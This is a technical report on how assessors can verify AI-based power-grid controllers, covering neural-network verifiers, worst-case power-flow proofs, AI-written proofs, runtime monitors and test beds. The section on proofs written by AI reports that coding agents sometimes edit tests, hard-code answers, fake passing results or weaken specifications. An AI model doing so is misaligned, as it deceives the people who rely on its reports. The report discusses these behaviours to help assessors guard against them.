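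This approach suits graphics processors, which can calculate bounds for thousands of branches at once. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition.

### Networks and rules in the 2026 competition

The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, while the results for 2026 cover 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

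| Network | Parameters | Rule | Proved | Refuted | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Gives suitable advice throughout a region of aircraft positions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Breaks grid limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Returns the drone to a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Hold in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
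| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Gives the same answer after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Give the same answer after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but the verifier settled every question about it. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound, even though the ones in this test were deliberately kept shallow and narrow to make verification easier. Large language models are transformers with billions of parameters. If the vendor builds the controller on one, it cannot expect a proof about the model itself, though it might prove something about a simple runtime monitor.

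An assessor should closely check the range each proof covers. Each image rule covers small changes to one picture, so 18 proofs cover 18 small sets of similar images and nothing between those sets. Researchers use such rules partly because nobody can write a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. The power-flow rules are also local, since each lets demand vary around one pattern with a known good solution. Local proofs are better than the same number of tests, but their value still depends on how well the chosen cases represent conditions in service. The ACAS Xu rules cover whole regions, which is closer to what a regulator needs for an operating domain.

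Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to resist small changes to its input. It classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that the classification would stay correct if every pixel changed slightly. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

### When the verifier is wrong

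Verifiers are software and have bugs too. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. An early-stage tool did so 955 times, which its author attributes partly to a last-minute bug. A more established tool did so 94 times, and even alpha-beta-CROWN did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

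The organisers don't know the right answer to most questions, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One verifier claimed proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and received full marks. Its claims may all be correct, but the test's designers had removed most questions with findable counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not reveal unsound verifiers.

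To fix this, verifiers should produce the derivation as well as the verdict, so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The organisers call this a longer-term goal. Until then, an assessor who receives a "proof" from a neural-network verifier may have only the verdict, and should at least repeat the verification with an unrelated tool.

Rounding causes another problem, because many verifiers treat calculations as exact while a real computer rounds each result. Under the competition's earlier rules, one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct, because the organisers allowed a small tolerance. A vendor can guard against rounding errors by proving slightly more than it needs, for example that the controller disconnects at least 510 megawatts when the rule requires 500.

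### Barrier certificates for controllers

The rules so far concern a single output. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the measurements it receives next, so one good decision doesn't guarantee that later ones will be good. Barrier certificates address this by defining a boundary that the system can never cross.

Suppose each second a controller reduces any deviation in grid frequency by a fifth, while changes in demand add at most 0.1 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.5 hertz now, it will be at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 hertz a second later. The same argument applies to every later second. The boundary at 0.5 hertz is therefore a barrier, and checking one step proves that the deviation will never cross it.

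For realistic systems, engineers often train a second neural network to represent the barrier. A verifier then has to prove that the region inside the barrier contains no unsafe state and that the system can't leave that region. The competition's safety certificates use this method. They cover common control tasks with two to six variables, whereas a national grid has thousands. The drone controller's proof uses a related idea, a quantity that keeps falling until the system is stable. The controller's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so the proof applies to that approximation.

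Formal verification work on grids has not yet covered the load-disconnecting controller. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a similar earlier design, in which one network proposes emergency actions and a learned barrier filters out those that would violate frequency or voltage limits. The designers checked the barrier on examples but did not prove that it holds. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) proposes learned functions to judge whether a grid will remain stable, and uses formal verification for small grids but only empirical checks for large ones. An assessor who reads "barrier certificate" in a vendor's documents should therefore ask whether anyone proved it, and for how large a grid.

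*Power System CBFs* also cites a stronger result for conventional models. Researchers calculated bounds that contain every path a standard test grid could take after a disturbance, and used them to verify that the grid would remain stable and within its voltage limits. The grid had 30 buses, which are points where lines, generators or customers connect.

### Worst cases in power flow

Verification of neural networks for grids has advanced furthest on a more routine task, the optimal power flow problem. Grid operators regularly solve this problem to find the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any equipment. A neural network can learn to predict the answer much faster than conventional software calculates it, but its prediction may violate a limit.

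Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate the largest violation such a network could produce. They used seven test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. For each grid, they drew 100,000 patterns of demand, varying every load independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They trained networks with three layers of 50 ReLUs on 80% of these patterns and kept the rest for testing. They then wrote each network as an exact optimisation problem and searched the whole range of demand for the largest violation. The table compares that proved worst case with the worst violation among all 100,000 samples, in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks per grid.

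| Grid | Generator limits, worst sample | Generator limits, proved worst case | Line limits, worst sample | Line limits, proved worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload the network caused in 100,000 samples was 16 megawatts, but the true maximum was 33 times larger. The network's average error on that grid was only about 0.3%. The bad inputs are presumably rare, since none of the samples came near them, but a test report would not have revealed them. On the 57-bus grid, the search proved that no demand in the range makes the network overload a line, which no number of samples could have shown.

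The calculation for these proofs took about five minutes on average on a laptop. Venzke and colleagues also found that the worst inputs lay at the edges of the range, and that a network's worst case shrinks greatly when its inputs are limited to a narrower range than the one used in training. For three of the grids, trimming the range of every load by 8 percentage points at each end cut all the worst cases by more than 80%. A vendor could therefore train its controller on more extreme conditions than those in the operating domain for which it seeks approval.

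The study also leaves out demand above 100% because the grid would often have to disconnect customers at that level, but the controller has to work in those conditions. Its simplified equations treat voltage as constant, so a proof built on them can't include a rule about voltage, even though excess voltage caused the Iberian blackout.

Later work tried to reduce the worst violations as well as measure them. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, built the physical equations into training and obtained smaller proved violations than with ordinary networks. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full equations, including voltage, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. During training, they used CROWN to bound the worst violation and penalised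 the network for it. Afterwards, they used alpha-beta-CROWN to find a guaranteed upper limit on violations. This verifier can only check whether violations stay below a given limit, so they ran it repeatedly with different limits to narrow the result. If it ran out of time, they kept the last limit it had proved.

They compared two designs. One predicts the settings of the generators and leaves a conventional program to calculate the state of the rest of the grid. This guarantees that supply matches demand, but the verifier can't trace its bounds through that program, so the proofs cover only the generators. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, which lets the verifier check all the limits, but the predicted supply and demand no longer match exactly. The second design was also much faster, at 6,780 to 60,397 times the speed of conventional software, compared with 40 to 140 times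 for the first. A vendor that expects to need a proof may have to choose a design that allows one from the start.

With the first design, the new training cut the proved worst-case violation of generators' power limits by at least 55%. It cut the worst-case voltage violation at generators to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 per unit (a tenth of nominal voltage) on the others. Giraud and colleagues call these ceilings on violations a basis for safe deployment. They are a real advance on sampled results, but a nonzero ceiling still allows violations, and a tenth of nominal voltage is a large one. An operator could accept it only if something else corrected the network's output.

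### Proofs written by AI

Much of the controller will be conventional software that reads the measurements, checks their time stamps and sends commands to the circuit breakers. The runtime monitor may be conventional software too. Engineers have long been able to prove such code correct, but they rarely do. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) attributes this to the extreme labour and expertise required.

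AI is removing much of that labour. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs for Iris, a logic for proving things about programs that share memory or run several tasks at once. Without human help, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, in the four core modules of Iris, and all 217 lemmas that verify parts of the standard library of Rust, a programming language popular for systems software. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of another 318 lemmas, and this agent proved them all.

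Other work from 2026 points the same way, with varying amounts of human help:

- In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the researchers had Claude Code prove part of a compiler correct. They gave general guidance and reviewed the proofs but wrote none themselves. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program that was correct as written, so this kind of proof matters for any controller.
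- *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a ten-step procedure that combines AI, testing and human review, and applies it to more than thirty published algorithms. Dafny is a language in which programmers write code and its specification together.
- *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects, on which the best combination of model and agent solved over 80%.

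None of these programs controls a power grid, but the methods should also work on the ordinary code in a controller. They don't make the neural network itself easier to verify, except by helping engineers write better verifiers, as they did with Vibecheck.

An assessor can accept a proof from an AI without trusting the AI, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the same approach in chip design, where a language model suggests properties or intermediate steps and a conventional tool confirms them. This is a large advantage over tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that coding agents sometimes change the tests, write the expected answers into the code or pretend that a failed test passed.

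An agent that can edit the specification could still cheat by weakening it until the proof becomes easy. Many proof systems also let the author mark a statement as assumed, and the checker then accepts it without proof. The assessor should therefore lock the specification before the agent starts and read the list of assumptions when it finishes.

Choosing the specification hasn't become much easier. Suppose the vendor proves that, whenever the measurements are fresh, the controller responds to a power shortage within half a second by disconnecting at least as much load as the grid is short of. A controller that always disconnects the whole country satisfies this rule, as does one that treats every measurement as stale and never acts. The vendor can exclude both by limiting unnecessary disconnections and defining "fresh" precisely. Even then, the specification may list a district full of solar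 panels as 40 megawatts of load when at midday it supplies power to the grid, and the proof would still succeed.

AI may well suggest rules that the vendor forgot, but somebody who knows the grid has to decide whether the specification's rules describe what the grid needs. That person no longer has to follow the proof, or even read most of the code, and can spend the time saved going through the specification line by line with the people who run the control room.

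## How far proofs reach in a physical plant

A proof about a grid controller applies to a model of the grid, even if control-room staff have checked the specification line by line. The controller will disconnect customers on the real grid, which may differ from that model. Most of the faults that engineers have found by using and attacking verified software occur where it interacts with code, data or equipment that nobody verified.

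### Where the remaining bugs were

CompCert, a compiler that turns C source code into machine instructions, has a machine-checked proof. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the proof establishes that compiled code behaves as the source code prescribes, provided that CompCert compiles the program successfully and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined.

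Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, was a hard test of this proof. Its developers ran the programs through 11 compilers and by 2011 had reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. In CompCert they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not fully cover. Two more bugs arose because the proof's model of a processor omitted a limit on the size of one number, but a later tool caught the resulting bad instructions. Csmith found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered. The developers used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its newest version produce wrong code.

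Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code linking the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | A server applied a duplicated message twice and overwrote newer data |
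| Specification | 2 | A check examined the wrong variable, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

The sample was small, just three research prototypes. Still, the load-disconnecting controller could easily have the same problem with duplicated messages. The server's design assumed a reliable network, but its code sent data in a way that can lose or repeat messages. A proof about the controller might likewise assume that each measurement arrives once and in order.

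Proofs written by AI have the same weakness. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove 49,280 conditions about it. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The fault appeared only when the software exchanged encrypted data with an independently written program.

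The proof checker can also be wrong. Lean, a widely used proof language, had a bug in its kernel, the part that checks each step, that was fixed in July 2026 (Lean, 2026). A malicious author could have used it to make the kernel accept a proof of anything. A separately written checker did not have this bug, although it had another. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) similarly describes using two checkers for each proof format, so that errors that would have gone unnoticed showed up as disagreements between the checkers. It identifies specifications as the remaining risk and reports that reviewers found defects even in published standards.

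### Metro lines and reactors

Railways have the best record of using proof in a physical system. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since October 1998, on software written with the B method. Engineers using B start from an abstract model of what the software must do, refine it step by step into code, and prove that each step agrees with the previous one. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of program code, and that nobody detected a bug in testing or in service after the proof was complete. Few programs of that size have gone two decades without a known bug, though the report comes from the company that sells the B tool, and a bug could exist undetected. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a signalling system developed with B now runs on more than 100 metro lines, and the European standard for railway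 software recommends formal methods at the two highest safety integrity levels.

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the railway engineers on line 14 used both proofs, through the B method, and a "vital coded processor". This computer stores its data in a code that exposes hardware errors while the trains are running, which no proof about the program could do.

*Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes work on the San Juan metro, where Siemens had formally proved the control software. The proof relied on assumptions about the layout of the rail network, which engineers had to validate separately. The usual B tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties, so the researchers used another tool. The grid controller depends on similar data, such as which circuit breaker serves which district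 and how much power each district draws. Some of this data changes every hour, unlike a track layout.

Nuclear engineers use CompCert itself. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe how their employer, Framatome, produces software for reactor protection. Control engineers draw the logic as a diagram of connected blocks, and a program translates the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, proves that the C code preserves every block and connection. CompCert then compiles the C code. Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert relied partly on unproved code to copy data in memory, a common operation, and they extended the proof to cover it. These steps give strong grounds to believe that the software does what the diagram specifies, but they don't show that the logic in the diagram would shut down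 a reactor in time.

### A short proof about a grid

The difficulty of covering equipment is clearest in a very simple example. Suppose that generators start to disconnect when the grid's frequency falls to 47.5 hertz. A backup device disconnects a fixed block of customers when it reads 47.95 hertz or less. The engineers assume that:

- the frequency never falls faster than 1 hertz per second;
- the device takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, accurate to within 0.05 hertz;
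- the circuit breakers open within 0.3 seconds of a reading that calls for action;
- disconnecting the block stops the fall.

The proof takes four steps. If a reading is above 47.95 hertz, the true frequency is above 47.90. The true frequency is still above 47.80 at the next reading. If the device acts on that reading, the breakers open while the frequency is above 47.50. The generators therefore stay connected.

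The reasoning is correct, but its conclusion applies to the grid only while the assumptions hold. If old breakers take 0.6 seconds instead of the assumed 0.3, the frequency could drop to 47.20 hertz. The assumed rate of fall may also go out of date, because a grid that replaces heavy spinning generators with solar panels usually loses frequency faster after a fault. If the frequency fell at 2 hertz per second, it could reach 47.10 hertz even with fast breakers.

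A frequency sensor stuck at 50 hertz would stop the device from ever acting. If the device also calculates how fast the frequency is falling, using readings taken 0.1 seconds apart and rounded to the nearest 0.01 hertz, rounding can make the rate wrong by 0.1 hertz per second, a tenth of the assumed maximum. A technician could also enter 47.59 instead of 47.95, or leave the device in test mode after maintenance.

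The specification is incomplete as well. It covers only frequency, so the device could have met it throughout the Iberian blackout without helping.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a much more ambitious case for proof. They distinguish between advanced AI turning out to be safe and people knowing with extremely high confidence that it is, and they argue that only proof can guarantee the second. Under their proposal, an AI system would have to supply a safety proof with its recommendation, so nobody would need to understand how it reached that recommendation. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs that lack them.

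*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what such a guarantee would need. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model. For the controller, the world model would describe how the grid responds when districts lose power. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be a limit on the probability of failure rather than a claim that failure is impossible.

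Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete world model. It should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for everything the real system might do and some things it can't. This is the best answer to the complaint that no model of a grid is exact. The engineers in the example could assume that breakers take up to 0.6 seconds and that the frequency falls at up to 2 hertz per second. The same proof then works if the backup acts at:

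47.5 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.6) + 0.05 = 48.95 hertz

The model can now be wrong about any particular breaker without endangering the grid. But the backup will also disconnect customers in milder disturbances, when the frequency would have recovered anyway. Engineers can nearly always make a model safer by widening its ranges, but if they widen them too far, the system based on it will be too cautious to be worth installing.

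### The dispute over physical models

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out software failures caused by certain internal flaws, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

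Dickson also argues that many dangers are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the necessary data. He writes that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether an unknown virus would harm people, and that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, an inspector would need to know that the machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered wiring.

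Omohundro replied in the comments that he agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In his view, engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He said he aimed to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that attackers of a specified kind cannot extract an encryption key.

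Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one on offer, since proving that a DNA machine can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body. This is a fair reply where somebody can write the list. It is less help against a third commenter's objection, which accepted that engineers can prove how their own program behaves, but not that they can prove it will never trigger a fault in somebody else's system. A grid controller could likewise obey every rule in its specification and still set off protective equipment in a neighbouring country.

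Part of the discussion turned to whether known physics could predict the freezing point of water from first principles. For a power grid this hardly matters. Engineers understand the electrical laws well enough, but they may not know how quickly a 40-year-old breaker will open tonight. The real disagreement is over whether a model can be accurate enough, or cautious enough, for the task, and that varies a great deal between tasks:

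| Claim to prove | What the model must contain | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The backup's code follows its rule | The behaviour of the programming language and processor | Engineers already do this |
| The backup keeps the frequency above 47.5 hertz | Limits on delays, sensor errors and the rate of fall | Feasible if the operator measures these limits and keeps them current |
| The AI saves the grid in every disturbance | The joint behaviour of thousands of generators, relays and loads | Related proofs exist only for small test grids |
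| Disconnection injures nobody | What customers are doing and which of them rely on medical equipment | No credible model |

Tegmark and Omohundro think people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely. Nothing in the record of verified software supports that for the last two rows. Dickson goes too far in the other direction when he treats the absence of proofs about the physical world as a reason to expect only rough approximations. The metro software helps keep real trains apart, and its proof depends on a few physical assumptions that engineers can check.

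He also predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models, and so far he has been right. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes machine-written proofs of about 600,000 lines that need essentially no manual review, though people still have to check that the theorem captures what they want. Progress on models is harder to demonstrate. Many researchers now train AI to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe to act on.

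Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. But many instances of an NP-complete problem can still be solved in practice. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, and the best tool in the 2026 competition still settled 94% of the questions.

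### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The UK has put £59 million into testing these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme of the government research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). Dalrymple led the programme from its launch in 2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

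The aims have since changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its mathematical tools. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. First-round projects could finish. Ammann, the new director, added in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

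The published results are still preliminary. ARIA is building an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write and check proofs. Its most prominently featured project concerns drug supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA does not report a verified AI controller running in a plant. The programme continues until the end of 2027.

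ARIA attributes its move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It does not say that Dickson was right about physical systems, but the move does favour problems that engineers can model exactly. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections used to run over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. Such a firewall could stop an attacker from sending commands to the controller's breakers, but it could not stop the controller from choosing the wrong commands itself.

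Ammann still lists control of physical systems as a later goal. She describes one design with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, where the guarantee covers all three together.

### Proving the monitor and the backup

Engineers have known this design since the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, here the AI, runs the plant as long as a simple backup controller could still rescue it. At every step, the monitor checks whether the backup will still be able to do so until the next step, and if not, hands control to the backup. The vendor has to prove that the backup works from any state in which it might take over, that the monitor hands over early enough, and that the switch between the two controllers works, but doesn't have to prove anything about the AI.

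In the running example, this relies mostly on the short proof about frequency. The AI decides which districts to disconnect until the frequency falls to 47.95 hertz, when the backup disconnects its fixed block. If the frequency starts at 50 hertz and falls by 1 hertz per second, the AI has about two seconds. With the more cautious threshold of 48.95 hertz, it has one second, or half a second if the frequency falls as fast as the model allows.

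The proof also requires that the backup have enough load to cut, but the AI may already have disconnected some of the customers in the backup's block. The vendor therefore has to reserve a block that the AI can never disconnect, and the grid operator has to make sure that this block is large enough at every hour of the year.

Handing over control also can't undo an excessive disconnection. If the AI cuts off half the country by mistake, restoring supply may take hours. Shielding guards against this by checking each command before it reaches the equipment. The shield could block any command that would disconnect a district supplying power to the grid, or that would cut far more load than the measured shortage. It could then substitute a permitted command or hand control to the backup. These checks are simple enough to prove correct and to run within milliseconds, but they depend on accurate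 meter readings.

The vendor also has to show that the running monitor matches the one in the proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks automatically generated monitor code against its specification. The tool relies on an ordinary compiler, and users must make sure their own compiler doesn't change the program's behaviour. Compiling the monitor with CompCert, as Framatome does with its reactor software, would remove much of that risk.

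The proof relies on limits on breaker times and rates of fall that are measured, not proved. If the monitor and the AI share a faulty sensor, both may fail together, so the monitor should have its own. The proof does not cover excess voltage unless the vendor adds a rule for it. It also does not show that the AI chooses districts better than conventional relays would, which is the reason for installing the AI.

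### Harm from needless fallback

A metro train can usually stop if its software detects a problem, which delays its passengers. The grid has no equally harmless response. When the backup acts unnecessarily, it blacks out homes, traffic lights and perhaps a clinic without a generator. Protective actions can also do harm in combination, as the generators' disconnections did in the Iberian blackout.

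At ten readings a second, the monitor makes about 315 million decisions a year, and any of them could trigger a needless fallback. If the regulator allows one needless fallback in ten years, fewer than one reading in three billion may needlessly trigger it. A single noisy sensor is unlikely to be that reliable. An attacker who could falsify its readings could also cause a blackout without tampering with the AI.

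The vendor can require three low readings in a row before the backup acts. That adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, so the threshold has to rise from 47.95 to 48.15 hertz for the proof to hold. With the higher threshold, the backup will take over in more disturbances that the AI would have handled with fewer disconnections. Comparing several sensors adds less delay, but a disturbance near the sensors could affect all of them at once.

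The separate limit on false alarms should therefore cover needless fallbacks and be supported by evidence. A regulator should also ask how often the backup would take over in simulated emergencies. If it takes over in nearly all of them, the proof may be sound and the grid at least as safe as before, but customers will get little benefit from the AI.

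## What simulated plants and adversarial tests can show

To count how often the backup would take over, testers have to stage emergencies. They do this on a test bed, a copy of the plant that they are free to break.

### How a test bed works

The cheapest test bed is all software. A program calculates the frequency, voltages and power flows on a model grid and sends them to the load-disconnecting controller as measurements. It then applies the controller's commands to the model and calculates what happens next, repeating this loop many times per simulated second. Recordings of past blackouts can't replace the loop, because they can show what the controller would have ordered but not what the order would have done to the grid. Engineers usually call the model a digital twin if they keep it up to date with data from the real plant.

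In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment replaces part of the software. The controller runs on the computer it will use in service, and its commands open a real circuit breaker. This can reveal that an old breaker takes 0.6 seconds to open, where a software test would have used the 0.3 seconds in the design documents.

A few laboratories have physical grids. *Test bed to bolster grid resiliency and security* (Himmelstein, 2022) describes one at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, with up to 16 miles of transmission line and 32 miles of distribution line that staff can rearrange. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), which includes machines that imitate a grid for real devices connected to them. The larger machine is rated at 20 megavolt-amperes, less than a thousandth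 of the load that Spain lost in April 2025. Physical test beds can therefore show how a breaker or a substation behaves, but the national grid around it still has to be simulated.

### A test campaign for the controller

A campaign for the controller might have five stages, with the pass criteria agreed before the first run:

| Stage | What testers vary | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random disturbances in software | Which power stations fail, the season and the hour | No failure in 30,000 runs |
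| Injected faults | Late or missing measurements, a stuck sensor, slow breakers | Frequency stays above 47.5 hertz despite any single fault, even if the backup has to act |
| Adversarial search | Anything within agreed limits, chosen to make the outcome worse | No failure within an agreed number of runs |
| Hardware in the loop | The few hundred worst cases so far | Same decisions as in software; breakers as fast as the simulator assumed |
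| Operators in the loop | Needless disconnections, lost communications, a change of shift | Staff notice a wrong disconnection and restore supply within a set time |

In one fault-injection run, the testers simulate a sunny midday, shut down power stations supplying 2,000 megawatts and delay every measurement by half a second. The controller disconnects a district that is supplying 40 megawatts from its rooftop solar panels, so the shortage grows to 2,040 megawatts. The testers then repeat the run without the delay. If the controller makes the same mistake, the delay was not the cause, and they can check its data on the district. The problem appears only if the simulator includes the solar panels, so an operator whose records omit them will get a clean result.

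Operators decide when to switch the controller off and how to restore supply, even though they can't intervene in a two-second emergency. Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in infrastructure partly by the time from detecting a failure to containing it, which this stage can measure. The measured time will probably be shorter than in a real failure, because the operators know they are in a drill and expect something to go wrong.

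The testers also need a rule for discarding runs. Simulators can crash or produce nonsense, and a vendor that sees a failure will be tempted to blame the simulator. If the vendor may dismiss one failure in 30,000 runs, a controller exactly at its limit of one failure in 10,000 demands passes about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

### Test beds for AI on the grid

INL has a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). *TAIGR*, the laboratory's own account of the launch, calls it a first-of-its-kind effort to identify and reduce the risks of grid management systems that use AI (Huffman, 2025). Utilities have long used statistical methods to forecast load, plan maintenance and monitor the grid, and the programme responds to the new problems that AI adds. INL worked with AVEVA, an industrial software company, to assess the safety and resilience of AI models on the grid, according to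 *AI Safety on the Electric Power Grid*, AVEVA's notice for a conference session. A regulator assessing the controller would need to know which disturbances INL used, which failures it saw and which software version it tested, and could not rely on the programme's existence or aims.

Sandia National Laboratories followed the usual progression from software to the field when it tested AI-driven controls for the power grid. According to Sandia Lab News, the controls respond in real time to changes in supply and demand, mainly to keep voltage within its limits. The team started with computer simulation, moved to laboratory tests with real grid hardware, and then demonstrated the controls at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. *Sandia Labs working to boost a resilient grid with AI* (Shein, 2026) links the work to data centres, whose demand is growing and hard to predict.

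Field sites are much more informative for voltage control than they would be for the load-disconnecting controller. Voltage changes from second to second, so a voltage controller that acted once a second at both sites would make 172,800 decisions a day. Those decisions are far from independent, since one second is much like the next, but a few months would cover hot afternoons, calm nights and some equipment faults. The load-disconnecting controller could run in Lubbock for the same months without once having to disconnect load.

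Other laboratories concentrate on attacks. NLR staff run adversarial exercises against AI tools meant to detect and limit cyberattacks on groups of small energy sources, such as solar panels and batteries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads that project, so the attackers at least work for a different organisation from the project's leaders. The exercises take place in a "cyber range", an isolated copy of the computers and networks that NLR can link to real devices. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced another facility, Mjölnir, for evaluating AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management.

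Thapa and colleagues warn that much research on AI security assumes offline tests, transparent models and attackers with limited abilities. Infrastructure operators have old equipment, models they can't inspect and short windows for testing. A cyber range reduces this mismatch only if it includes the old equipment.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests sample the conditions the controller is likely to meet, while an adversarial test looks for those it handles worst. The searcher uses the result of each run to choose the next, which is possible because a simulator shows how close each run came to failure as well as whether it passed. If the frequency fell to 48.6 hertz in one run and 48.2 in the next, the second run was closer to the failure threshold of 47.5, so the searcher continues in that direction.

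Suppose the controller fails only when four conditions are all in the worst 5% of their ranges: the rate at which frequency falls, the measurement delay, the breaker time and solar output. If the conditions are independent, this happens in one disturbance in 160,000, and a set of 30,000 random tests would have about an 83% chance of missing it. A tester could instead try ten settings of the first condition, keep the worst, and do the same for the other three. If each condition makes the outcome steadily worse, this search finds the failure in 40 runs.

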